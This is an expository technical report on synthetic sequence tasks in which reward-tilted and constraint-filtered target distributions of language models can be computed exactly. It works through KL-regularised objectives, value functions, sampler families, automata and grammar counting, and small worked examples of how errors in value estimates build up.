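# Synthetic text tasks with exactly computable reward-tilted target distributions

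## What a reward-tilted target is and why a known answer helps

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It generates a text one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character), and the text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A reward-tilted target is a second distribution, made by multiplying each text's probability by a factor that usually grows with the text's quality, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Engineers aim for such a distribution when they fine-tune a chatbot on human preferences or make a model's output obey a grammar. Nobody can compute the target for ordinary text, so nobody can directly measure how far a method's output is from it. Researchers have therefore built small artificial tasks, with short strings and few symbols, in which they can compute the target exactly or draw exact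 samples from it.

### The target and its parts

The definitions here follow Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The starting distribution, p0, is the base model. The potential, φ, gives every complete text x a non-negative number. The target is then

target(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / Z, with Z = the sum of p0(x) · φ(x) over all texts x.

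Z is the partition function. In work on human preferences the potential is usually exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the reward of the text and β is a positive temperature. A smaller β increases the effect of a given difference in reward. (Zhao and colleagues write exp(βr), so their β is the inverse of this one.) The potential may also take only the values 0 and 1. The target is then the base model conditioned on a constraint, also called the filtered distribution, and Z is the probability that a sample from the base model meets the constraint. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Texts with a curse word get probability zero, and all others keep their relative probabilities.

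As a small example, let the texts be the eight binary strings of length 3, let the base model give each of them probability 1/8, and let the potential be 2 raised to the number of ones. Then 000 has potential 1, the three strings with a single one have potential 2, the three with two ones have potential 4, and 111 has potential 8. The potentials add up to 27, so Z = 27/8. Multiplying each base probability by the string's potential and dividing by Z gives 111 a target probability of 8/27, about 0.30, and 000 a target probability of 1/27. The target favours strings with more ones, but 19/27 of its probability is still on strings other than 111.

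### Why KL-regularised reward maximisation leads to this target

The usual recipe for training on human preferences does not mention a target distribution. It asks for a sampler q with high average reward that stays close to the base model, and it measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average, over texts drawn from p, of log(p(x)/q(x)); it is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The objective is

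J(q) = average reward under q − β · KL(q‖p0).

To see where its maximum lies, write the reward as β · log exp(r(x)/β) and move it inside the logarithm of the KL term. The objective becomes −β times the average, under q, of log[q(x) / (p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β))]. The denominator is the numerator of the target, which equals Z · target(x). Taking Z out of the logarithm leaves

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖target).

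The first term is the same for every sampler, so the target is the unique optimum, with a score of β log Z. Any other sampler falls short by exactly β · KL(q‖target). In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) call this shortfall the KL-regularised regret and conclude that optimising the objective and sampling approximately from the target are the same problem. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence in *Agentic Monte Carlo*. They cannot retrain a commercial model they can access only through an interface, so they try to sample from what would have been the target distribution of that training.

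In the example, let the reward be the number of ones and set β = 1/ln 2, about 1.44, so that exp(r/β) is the potential already chosen. The best possible score is then β ln(27/8), about 1.755. The base model has an average reward of 1.5 and no penalty, so it scores 1.5. A sampler that always outputs 111 gets the full reward of 3, but its penalty is β ln 8, which is also 3, so it scores 0, much worse than the untrained base model.

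Without the penalty, the same sampler becomes optimal. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it is a property of the objective. Even with perfect exploration and a reward that captures human preferences perfectly, pure reward maximisation puts all probability on the highest-scoring text. They distinguish the error of choosing a target that does not express what people want from the error of failing to approximate the chosen target. Artificial tasks test only for the second error, because their designers define the target and any gap between it and the output is due to the sampler.

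### From whole texts to next tokens

The potential is defined on finished texts, but a language model chooses each token before the later ones exist. The value function V therefore assigns each prefix the expected potential of the finished text when the base model completes that prefix. The value of the empty prefix is Z, and the value of any other unfinished prefix is the average of the values one token further on, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities. Papers on sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method described below, call the same function the optimal twist.

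Suppose the exact values are available. The target probability of a prefix is the sum of the target probabilities of all texts that begin with it, and this sum works out as p0(prefix) · V(prefix) / Z. Dividing that expression for a prefix with one more token by the expression for the prefix alone gives

target(next token | prefix) = p0(next token | prefix) · V(prefix + next token) / V(prefix).

The target's exact next-token distribution is therefore base probability times value, renormalised over the possible next tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues give a short proof of this and credit the observation to earlier work.

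In the example, each remaining digit multiplies the expected potential by 3/2, the average of 1 and 2. The prefix 1 therefore has value 2 · (3/2)² = 9/2, and the prefix 0 has value (3/2)² = 9/4. The first value is twice the second, and the base model gives both digits equal probability, so the first token should be 1 with probability 2/3. The same ratio holds at the second and third positions, so the probability of 111 is (2/3)³ = 8/27, as before.

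### Three distances

The literature uses three measures of how far a sampler is from the target, and each counts errors differently. Forward KL, KL(target‖sampler), averages over texts drawn from the target, so it is large when the sampler misses texts that are likely under the target. Reverse KL, KL(sampler‖target), averages over the sampler's own output and is large when that output contains texts that are unlikely under the target. It is the divergence in the regret formula above. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Twice the square of the total variation never exceeds the KL in either direction, so a small KL guarantees a small total variation.

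The table sets the always-111 sampler beside the base model and an exact sampler, with natural logarithms throughout.

| Sampler | Mean reward | Objective J | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 2 | 1.755 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.170 | 0.177 | 0.241 |
| Always 111 | 3 | 0 | infinite | 1.216 | 0.704 |

For the last row, the reverse KL is log(1 ÷ 8/27) = log(27/8), and multiplying it by β gives the regret of 1.755. The total variation is 19/27, the probability the target assigns to everything except 111. The forward KL is infinite because the target can produce 000 and the sampler cannot, so the average includes a division by zero.

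An infinite score is awkward in practice because a single missed text is enough to cause it. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of samplers for rare model behaviours, therefore caps each text's contribution at 50. With that cap, the always-111 sampler would have a forward KL of about 34.8, still far above the base model's 0.17.

Its reverse KL, by contrast, is modest, and this holds generally. If a sampler matches the target's relative probabilities on some set of texts and produces no others, its reverse KL is −log ρ, where ρ is the target probability of the set. A sampler that misses half of the target's probability therefore has a reverse KL of only 0.69.

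### What reward and constraint satisfaction leave out

Most evaluations of language models report average reward or the share of outputs that pass a test. Average reward ranks the table's worst sampler first, with 3 against the exact sampler's 2. Checking whether a sampler has the correct average would not fix this, because many distributions have the same average. A sampler that always outputs 110 has an average reward of exactly 2, but its total variation from the target is 23/27, which is worse than that of a sampler that always outputs 111.

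Checking whether samples satisfy a constraint also fails to show whether a sampler matches its target. If the potential is instead 1 for strings with at least two ones and 0 for the rest, the filtered distribution gives 110, 101, 011 and 111 a probability of 1/4 each. A sampler that always outputs 111 satisfies the constraint every time, as the exact sampler does, but it never produces the other three strings, which hold three quarters of the target's probability.

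Rohatgi and colleagues saw this pattern with a trained model. They had it complete a bracket sequence in which every bracket must close correctly, and drew 3,000 completions with each of many decoding methods. One method considered 32 candidates for each token and kept the one with the highest estimated value. It was right 92.6% of the time, but all its correct completions were the same string. The paper's proposed method was about as accurate, at 93.2%, and produced 137 different correct strings. Counting distinct strings exposes a collapse this extreme, but it would not detect a sampler that produces many strings in the wrong proportions. Detecting that requires the target's probabilities, or at least a good supply of exact samples.

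### Why ordinary text gives no such answer

The example needed a sum over eight strings. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) reweights a language model in the same way, but its vocabulary has 50,096 tokens and the model generates 40 of them. The partition function is then a sum of 50,096 to the power 40 terms, roughly 10 to the power 188. Computing the value function exactly is typically intractable too, because it requires summing over all completions of a prefix.

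Without Z, the distances can't be computed either. Zhao and colleagues write each KL divergence as an average that can be estimated, plus or minus log Z, and the forward direction also requires samples from the target. One can estimate Z by averaging p0(x) · φ(x) / q(x) over the sampler's own draws, which is sound if the sampler can produce every text that has nonzero probability under the target. The always-111 sampler cannot. Each of its draws contributes (1/8) · 8 / 1 = 1, so its estimate of Z is always 1, while the true value is 27/8. With that estimate, the formula for reverse KL gives 0, the value for a perfect sampler, however many draws are taken.

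Researchers have partly worked around this problem. Zhao and colleagues show that a single exact sample from the target makes it possible to bound log Z from above as well as below. Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses of at most 50 tokens to each of 20 prompts from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. They kept the responses that showed a given behaviour, which are exact samples from the filtered distribution. This works for a small model and for behaviours that appear in at least about one in 100,000 responses. In an artificial task with a few thousand possible strings, a researcher can compute Z by adding up the terms. For some longer strings, automata and dynamic programming can compute the same sum without listing every string.

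### The main families of samplers

The methods under test fall into a handful of families.

Rejection sampling draws a complete text from the base model and accepts it with probability proportional to its potential, repeating until one is accepted. The method is exact, and the average number of draws per accepted text is proportional to the largest ratio of target to base probability. In the example, that ratio is 64/27, which means about 2.4 draws per accepted string. For the same task with 100 digits, the ratio is (4/3)¹⁰⁰, or about three trillion.

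Best-of-n draws n texts from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. It is popular and takes little compute, but its output distribution does not converge to the target as n grows. In the example, the chance of returning 111 is 1 − (7/8)ⁿ, which exceeds the correct 8/27 at n = 3 and reaches 88% at n = 16.

Value-guided decoding samples each token in proportion to its base probability times an estimated value, which usually comes from a network trained on the base model's completions. With exact values, it samples the target in a single pass, so the 100-digit task takes 100 steps instead of trillions of draws. With estimated values, how closely the output matches the target depends on how errors in those values affect the finished text.

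Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial texts in parallel. After a step, it weights each text by the ratio of its new estimated value to its previous one, then resamples, which tends to copy prefixes with high weights and drop those with low weights. In the example, the prefixes 1 and 0 receive weights of 4/3 and 2/3. The final weights use the true potential, and under standard conditions the result approaches the target as the number of texts increases, even if the intermediate values are wrong.

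Markov chain Monte Carlo runs a random walk whose long-run distribution is the target. VGB, the walk introduced by Rohatgi and colleagues, moves on a tree of partial texts, and each move either adds a token or erases the last one. Erasing gives the walk a chance to undo an early choice that looks bad in light of later values.

Trained generators, or amortised samplers, are models fine-tuned to produce target-like texts directly, so most of the computation happens during training and each later sample takes little. Zhao and colleagues class proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, as minimising reverse KL, and distributional policy gradients (DPG) as minimising forward KL. Because reverse KL only lightly penalises a generator for missing texts that the target favours, PPO seems more likely than DPG to cause mode collapse, in which a generator produces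 only a few of those texts or groups of texts.

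## How the target is computed exactly

Comparing any of these samplers with its target requires Z. Adding up its terms one by one works for any base model and potential, but only for short strings. For longer strings, the base model and the potential must both have enough structure that many prefixes share the same sum over continuations, which can then be computed once for all of them.

### Listing every string

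An alphabet of *a* symbols gives *aⁿ* strings of length *n*, and enumeration requires evaluating the base probability and the potential once for each string. DNA's four letters are a common choice of alphabet. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) studies generative flow networks, which learn to generate objects with probability proportional to a reward. This target is a reward-tilted distribution with a uniform base model. Two of the paper's benchmarks use DNA strings, one with length 8 (65,536 strings) and the other with length 10 (1,048,576 strings). The reward is how strongly a certain protein binds to the string, as measured in the laboratory. A computer can sum a million terms in a moment, but at length 30 there would be about 10¹⁸.

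Even when the target is known exactly, a finite sample from a generator is noisy. *gfnx* (2025), a software library for training these networks, scores a generator on the length-8 task by the total variation between the true distribution and the frequencies of the last 200,000 strings drawn during training. That is about three draws per possible string, too few to estimate the probabilities accurately. If the target were uniform, even a perfect sampler would score about 0.22 on average instead of 0. *gfnx* therefore reports a perfect sampler's score beside those of the trained generators.

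*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* instead reports the relative error of the average reward. For the networks in its experiments, this error was strongly correlated with a standard goodness-of-fit statistic (median R² of 0.87), but the correlation may not hold for other samplers, such as the always-110 sampler above.

### Counting with an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite number of states and a rule that maps each state and input symbol to one next state. It accepts a string if the last symbol leads to an accepting state. Two prefixes that lead to the same state have the same acceptable completions, so it is enough to count them once per state instead of once per prefix.

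Take binary strings of length 4 that must contain 11, with a base model that gives all 16 strings equal probability. Three states are enough:

- Start: 11 has not appeared, and the last symbol, if any, is 0. A 0 leads back to Start and a 1 leads to One.
- One: 11 has not appeared, and the last symbol is 1. A 0 leads to Start and a 1 leads to Done.
- Done: 11 has appeared. Both symbols lead back to Done, which is the accepting state.

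The table gives the number of acceptable completions from each state. When no symbols remain, only Done counts as a success. Every later entry is the sum of two entries from the row above, one for the state that 0 leads to and one for the state that 1 leads to.

| Symbols still to come | Start | One | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
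| 4 | 8 | 11 | 16 |

Generation begins in Start with four symbols left. The entry for that case is 8, so 8 of the 16 strings qualify and Z = 1/2. If the first symbol is 1, the automaton moves to One with three symbols left, and 5 completions are acceptable. If the first symbol is 0, the automaton stays in Start, and 3 completions are acceptable. The first symbol is therefore 1 with probability 5/8 under the filtered distribution, compared with 1/2 under the base model.

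The value function gives the same answer. Five of the eight completions of the prefix 1 succeed, so the prefix's value is 5/8. Its target probability is its base probability times its value, divided by Z, which is (1/2 · 5/8) ÷ (1/2) = 5/8.

Sampling continues in the same way. After a first 1, the next symbol is 1 with probability 4/5, because 4 of the 5 acceptable completions start with 1. The string 1011 has probability 5/8 · 1/5 · 1 · 1 = 1/8, the same as each of the other seven acceptable strings.

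The computation takes one addition per transition at each step, or about nm additions for strings of length n and an automaton with m transitions. Here that is 24 additions, more than the 16 possible strings. At length 30, the same automaton needs 180 additions, while there are about 1.07 billion possible strings.

The base model does not have to be uniform, because probabilities can replace counts. The potential can also take values other than 0 and 1. For instance, changing the first row to 0.1, 0.1 and 1 makes strings without 11 less likely under the target rather than impossible.

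### The motif task

*Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) builds a family of tasks on this principle. The base process generates strings of 30 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A filter keeps only the strings that contain a fixed substring, called the motif. The motifs are 10 to 14 bits long, and the share of all strings that contain the motif falls from roughly 1% for the shorter motifs to 0.1% for the longer ones.

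An automaton for a 14-symbol motif needs only 15 states, one for each number of symbols matched so far, from 0 to 14. Parshakova and colleagues intersect this kind of automaton with the one for the base process, then renormalise the result by dynamic programming. This gives a probabilistic automaton, in which the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to one. It generates the filtered distribution directly, so they can draw exact samples without rejecting any.

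In a variant, 90% of the strings come from the automaton that requires the motif and 10% from one that excludes it. This mixture is also a reward-tilted target. For a 14-symbol motif, its potential is about 8,700 times larger for strings with the motif than for strings without it.

The automaton also gives the entropy of the true distribution, which is the average of −log p(x). For a state q whose transitions have probability w and lead to states q′, the entropy of what remains is

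H(q) = the sum, over transitions out of q, of w · (−log w + H(q′)).

In the length-4 example, a first symbol of 1 leaves 5 equally likely completions, and a first symbol of 0 leaves 3. The formula gives 5/8 · (log 8/5 + log 5) + 3/8 · (log 8/3 + log 3) = log 8, as it should for eight equally likely strings. A 14-symbol motif has 17 possible positions in a string of 30 and leaves 16 symbols free, so about 1.11 million strings contain it. The logarithm of that number is 13.9 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). This agrees with the 0.449 nats per symbol that Parshakova and colleagues report for one motif, if the end-of-string marker counts as a 31st symbol.

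The target's entropy is the baseline for scoring a trained generator. The generator's cross-entropy, the average of −log q(x) over strings drawn from the target, equals this entropy plus the forward KL. Parshakova and colleagues can therefore estimate the forward KL from 5,000 test strings by subtracting the entropy from the cross-entropy.

Parshakova and colleagues know exactly the process that generates their data, but their method also involves another tilted distribution that they cannot compute. They train a recurrent neural network on a sample of strings, then multiply its probability by exp(λ · features), where the features record such things as whether the motif is present. The network's next-symbol probabilities depend on the whole prefix, so Z for this tilted network cannot be computed from a small table of states. They see no obvious way to build a recurrent network for even the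 simplest filter, one that keeps only strings containing a given symbol, whereas a probabilistic automaton can be filtered this way by a routine intersection.

They then train a final generator to imitate the tilted network. The generator's distance from the automaton therefore combines the tilted network's error in modeling the data with the generator's error in imitating that network. Testing only the sampler requires using the known process itself as the base model.

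### Grammars and nesting

An automaton with a fixed number of states cannot check arbitrarily deep nesting, such as brackets that must close in the right order. A context-free grammar can describe such nesting with rules that replace a symbol with a sequence of symbols until only characters remain. For example, two rules generate all balanced strings of round brackets: S becomes (S)S, or S becomes the empty string.

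Let D(k) be the number of balanced strings with k pairs. The first bracket and its partner enclose i pairs, and the other k − 1 − i pairs follow them. Hence

D(k) = the sum of D(i) · D(k − 1 − i) for i from 0 to k − 1, with D(0) = 1.

The recursion gives 1, 2, 5 and 14 balanced strings for one to four pairs, so 14 of the 256 bracket strings of length 8 are balanced. An exact sampler picks i, the number of pairs inside the first bracket pair, with probability proportional to its term in the sum. It then samples the string inside that pair and the string after it in the same way. With three pairs, for example, the first bracket pair encloses zero, one or two pairs with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. For a grammar in which every rule produces either two symbols or one letter, this kind of recursion takes on the order of n² operations per rule for strings of length n.

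The recursion counts derivations, the different ways of applying the rules. This equals the number of strings only if each string has a single derivation. *A Unifying Perspective on Succinct Data Representations* (2023) notes that dynamic programming counts the strings of such unambiguous grammars in polynomial time. For ambiguous grammars, the recursion overcounts. Suppose S becomes SS or the letter a. The only string of length 3 is aaa, but the recursion returns 2, because the rules can group the first two letters together or the last two.

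Exactly counting the strings of length n that a general grammar generates is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the assignments that make a logical formula true. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for either problem. Meel and de Colnet (2024), in *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS*, gave the first polynomial-time randomised algorithm that approximates the count to any chosen relative error ε. The algorithm is far from practical, because its best known running time is on the order of g¹⁴ · n⁵⁷ / ε⁴ for a grammar of size g, multiplied by a factor that depends on the failure probability (Sun and Meel, 2026, *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*). The designer of an artificial task can avoid the problem by writing an unambiguous grammar.

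### Hidden Markov and bigram models

Hidden Markov models resemble language somewhat more than uniform random symbols do, and they still permit exact conditioning. At each step, the model is in one of h hidden states. It emits a token and then moves to the next state, each with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The future depends on the past only through the hidden state and the automaton state, so the table above needs only one entry for each pair of these states.

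*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) proves that sampling n tokens with h hidden states and m automaton transitions takes on the order of nmh² operations. With 64 tokens, 128 hidden states and 50 transitions, that is about 52 million operations. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) contains an earlier version of the calculation for keyword constraints. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the calculation to deterministic pushdown automata, which have a stack as well as states and can therefore check nesting. The extended calculation gives the probability that the stack is empty after exactly n tokens. *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (2026) applies a similar recursion when the tokens are already known and the constraint concerns the path of hidden states. If Z is 0, no path satisfies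 the constraint.

In text generation, researchers mostly use the hidden Markov model alongside a larger language model. They fit it to the larger model's output and use its completion probabilities to approximate the larger model's. The conditioning is then exact only for the hidden Markov model, so the hidden Markov model has to be the base model for the target to be computed exactly.

In *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) get their reference values from an even simpler model, a bigram model, in which each symbol depends only on the previous one. They study language models whose output passes through a transducer, an automaton that rewrites one string as another. Their main example converts raw bytes into the word units of the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus. The probability that the converted text begins with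 a given sequence of words is the sum of the base model's probabilities over all byte strings whose converted text begins that way. In this report's terms, the potential is 1 for those byte strings and 0 for all others, and the sum is Z.

They trained the bigram model on Wikipedia text and combined it with the transducer into one automaton. The texts have no fixed length, so there is no last step from which to count backwards. Instead, let T hold the transition probabilities and f the stopping probabilities. The total probability β of finishing from each state then satisfies

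β = f + Tβ, and therefore β = (I − T)⁻¹ f.

A forward pass gives α, the probability of having just emitted the required words and being in a given state. Summing α × β over all states gives the exact Z. This transducer allows at most one accepting path per byte string, which prevents the overcounting that multiple paths would cause, as with grammars.

Comparison with the exact values showed a large error in an established method. That method saves computation by discarding the least likely partial byte strings. It returns the same number on every run, so repeating it doesn't show how much probability it has lost. On ten Wikipedia paragraphs taken together, its relative error was close to 1, meaning it missed almost all of the probability. An estimator that discards partial strings at random and reweights the rest reduced the error to 0.17.

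Snæbjarnarson and colleagues have no exact values for these paragraphs under GPT-2, an early neural language model, so they can only compare estimators with one another. Two unbiased estimators agreed within 0.5 nats on one paragraph but differed by 4.7 nats on all ten. This comparison alone does not show how far either estimate is from the exact value.

They also checked their estimators on DNA, by listing every DNA string that translates into a given sequence of amino acids. This works only for short sequences. Three different DNA triplets code for the amino acid isoleucine, so 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) DNA strings translate into a run of 100 isoleucines.

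### Three grades of knowledge

These constructions give the exact probability of any string under the target. Other tasks provide only exact samples, or only the unnormalised density p0 · φ with an estimate of Z. The distances a researcher can measure depend on which of these is available.

| Known about the target | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
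| Exact samples only | Differences between samplers | No | Lower bounds |
| Unnormalised density, estimated Z | Estimates from importance weights | Differences between samplers; the level depends on the estimate of Z | Estimates from importance weights |

With exact probabilities and few strings, one can compute all three distances by summing over every string. For longer strings, one can estimate them from samples. Forward KL is the average of log(target(x)/q(x)) over draws from the target, where q(x) is the sampler's probability of producing string x. Reverse KL is the average of log(q(x)/target(x)) over draws from the sampler, and total variation is the average of max(0, 1 − q(x)/target(x)) over draws from the target. A trained generator supplies q(x), but sequential Monte Carlo, best-of-n and random walks usually do not. For these, one has to estimate q(x) by counting how often each string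 appears, which introduces the noise already seen in the DNA task.

Rejection sampling from a pretrained model gives exact samples from the target but not their probabilities, though the acceptance rate gives an estimate of Z. A sampler's average −log q(x) over these samples is its forward KL plus the target's entropy, which is unknown but the same for every sampler. Comparing the averages therefore shows which sampler is closer to the target in forward KL, and by how much, but not how far either is from the target. For any set of texts, the difference between its probability under the target and under a sampler is a lower bound on total variation. For example, if 30% of the exact samples and 10% of a sampler's outputs begin with a question, the total variation is at least 0.2, apart from sampling noise.

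When only the unnormalised density is available, the KL-regularised objective can still be used to compare samplers. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) derives an identity that links this objective to reverse KL for a general base distribution. The difference between two samplers' objectives therefore gives the difference between their reverse KLs, because Z cancels. Computing the reverse KL of a single sampler still requires log Z.

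The usual estimate of log Z is the logarithm of an average of importance weights. The average is unbiased, but its logarithm tends to be too low because the logarithm is concave. Reverse KL includes log Z with a plus sign, so it also tends to be too low, which makes the sampler appear closer to the target than it is. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) compares a model conditioned on a desired property with an exact tilt of the same model's unconditioned distribution. The conditioned model's estimated KL from this target was 51–56% of the unconditioned model's. The paper warns that the KL values are probably underestimates where the effective sample size is small, meaning that a few samples carry most of the weight.

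### Where exactness ends

The automaton, hidden Markov and bigram methods all summarise the past in a limited number of states. In a general autoregressive model, the next-token probabilities can depend on every earlier token, so each prefix may have a different distribution over continuations. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that computing Z is then #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments. This holds even when the only constraint is that the text has exactly L tokens, counting the end marker.

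Their proof turns a logical formula with m variables into a language model. The model emits m random bits, which set the variables to true or false. The text then ends if these settings make the formula true, and otherwise ends after one more symbol. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, but the probability that a text has exactly m + 1 tokens, counting the end token, is the fraction of settings that make the formula true. For the formula "v1 or v2", this fraction is 3/4. For a long formula, no known method computes this fraction efficiently.

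Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the construction also rules out any general approximation method with a guaranteed relative error. Such a method could distinguish zero from a positive number, and so could be used to determine whether any setting makes the formula true.

The constraint in this proof needs only a very simple automaton, so the difficulty comes from the base model. But the result concerns the worst case over all models with easily computed next-token probabilities, including models built around a hard formula, so it does not prove that a particular trained model and constraint are intractable. Some constraints are easy for every model. For example, conditioning on a fixed beginning only requires starting generation from it.

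Exact samples can be easy to draw even when next-token probabilities are hard to compute. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) mentions long pseudorandom strings, which a program can derive from a short random seed, although the visible part of a string does not reveal how it continues. The paper characterises the distributions that a sampler can efficiently produce token by token using only the preceding output. Parshakova and colleagues had already noted a related case, binary strings that pass a cryptographic test. A tilted model can represent this distribution perfectly, but an autoregressive network cannot learn it from samples. If a trained generator failed on such a task, one could infer little about its training method.

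Some constraints take too much computation to handle exactly but can be approximated with a guarantee. Sun and Meel consider nondeterministic finite automata, in which the same symbol can lead from one state to several. These can be much smaller than deterministic ones. For example, requiring the kth token from the end to be one of a set of keywords takes a number of states proportional to k in a nondeterministic automaton, but on the order of 2ᵏ in a deterministic one. However, a string can have several accepting paths, so counting paths overcounts strings, as with ambiguous grammars. Sun and Meel therefore order the states and count each completion only for the path that takes the earliest possible state at every step.

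Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the text and keeps small random samples of completions for each pair of automaton state and hidden Markov state. It uses these samples to estimate the probability that a text starting with a given prefix will satisfy the constraint. With high probability, the estimates for all prefixes of a given text are within a relative error ε of the hidden Markov model's exact values. The running time grows with n², h², 1/ε² and the cube of the number of automaton states. In tests with 500 constraints and a time limit of 256 seconds, the method produced valid text every time with Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model, while the exact method for deterministic automata succeeded in 217 cases.

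The guarantee for whole texts is weaker. Sun and Meel bound the total variation by nε, where n is the number of tokens. They used ε = 0.1 and texts of up to 64 tokens. At 64 tokens the bound is 6.4, which guarantees nothing because total variation cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.1 at that length, ε would have to be 64 times smaller, and the 1/ε² term means the calculation would need about 4,000 times as much computation.

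The actual errors were much smaller. A brute-force calculation finished within the time limit for 232 of the 500 constraints, and the largest relative error among them was about 0.003. If no prefix had a larger error, the bound for 64 tokens would be about 0.2. Even then, the bound would be relative to the language model guided by exact values from the hidden Markov model, and Sun and Meel do not bound the difference between those values and the language model's own.

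## Proofs on small examples

In the simplest synthetic tasks, one can work out by hand both the target distribution and a sampler's exact output distribution. The calculation gives the distance between the two at every length and identifies the step that causes it. Much of this work is about how small errors in the estimated values affect value-guided decoding.

### A small bias that builds up

Rohatgi and colleagues consider strings of length H over the symbols a, b and c. The base model gives all 3ᴴ strings equal probability, and the potential is 1 for strings without c and 0 for the rest. The target is therefore uniform over the 2ᴴ strings made of a and b. Each remaining symbol is a or b with probability 2/3, so the exact value of a prefix of length h is (2/3)ᴴ⁻ʰ if it contains no c and 0 otherwise.

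Now suppose the estimated value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the last symbol is a, and exact otherwise. At each step, guided decoding weights a, b and c in the ratio 1 + ε : 1 : 0. It therefore picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2, an excess of roughly ε/4. For ε = 0.1, the probability is 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. The sampler never picks c, so all its strings satisfy the constraint.

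Over a whole string, the excess adds about εH/4 a's. Under the target, the number of a's has a standard deviation of √H/2, so the shift is about ε√H/2 standard deviations. Within each of the two distributions, strings with the same number of a's are equally likely. The total variation between them therefore equals that between two binomial distributions with success probabilities 1/2 and (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). It is about 0.2 · ε√H for small shifts and approaches 1 for large ones. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a general lower bound proportional to the smaller of ε√H and 1. The table gives the values for ε = 0.1.

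| Horizon H | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, sampler | Total variation | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238.1 | 0.98 | 11.3 |

The reverse KL grows in proportion to H, because every token adds the same 0.00113 nats. To keep the total variation below 0.1 at 1,000 tokens, the error in the values would have to be under about 1.6%.

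### A value estimate that lags by one token

A second example from the same paper uses binary strings, a uniform base model and a potential of e raised to the number of ones. Each remaining digit multiplies the expected potential by (1 + e)/2, about 1.859. Under the target, each digit is 1 with probability e/(1 + e), about 0.731, independently of the others.

The estimate is the exact value of the prefix without its last digit. Both candidates for the next digit then have the same estimated value, so guided decoding picks each with probability 1/2. Its output distribution is the base model's, as if there were no guidance at all. The reverse KL per digit is

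½ · log[(1/2) ÷ (e/(1 + e))] + ½ · log[(1/2) ÷ (1/(1 + e))] = log((1 + e)/2) − 1/2 ≈ 0.120 nats.

At 100 digits, the total is 12 nats and the total variation is about 0.98, even though no estimate is off by more than a factor of 1.859. Rohatgi and colleagues obtain the same target from a reward equal to the share of ones, with β = 1/H. Under that reward, the best possible score is 0.62 at every length, and guided decoding scores 0.5.

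### A random walk that can erase tokens

The lagging estimate contains no information about the next digit, but it does contain information about the previous one. A sampler could use it if it were able to go back. VGB, the backtracking walk that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, starts from the empty text and repeats the following step a fixed number of times:

1. With probability 1/2, leave the text as it is.
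2. Otherwise, give each possible next token a weight equal to its base probability times the estimated value of the extended text. Give the option of erasing the last token a weight equal to the estimated value of the current text.
3. Choose one of these options with probability proportional to its weight.

The walk can only remove the last token from a finished text and can only add a token to the empty text. For finished texts, it uses the true potential instead of an estimate.

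In the lag example, the walk still adds ones and zeros equally often until the last position. But when it moves from an unfinished text, it erases a final 0 with probability 0.65 and a final 1 with probability 0.41. In the a/b/c example with ε = 0.1, the walk adds too many a's, but it also erases them more often. Except at the last positions, it erases a final a in 51.2% of its moves and a final b in 48.8%.

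These corrections are exactly the right size in the long run. The prefixes form a tree, with an edge from each prefix to each of its one-token extensions. Each edge has a weight equal to the base probability of the longer text times that text's estimated value. Multiplying all the weights in step 2 by the base probability of the current text does not change the choice probabilities, and the products are the weights of the edges that meet at that text. The walk therefore chooses among edges in proportion to fixed weights, and each edge has the same weight from both ends. In the long run, such a walk spends time at each text in proportion to the total weight of its edges. A finished text x has only one edge, with weight p0(x) · φ(x), the numerator of the target, so the finished texts appear in the correct proportions even if the values of unfinished texts are wrong.

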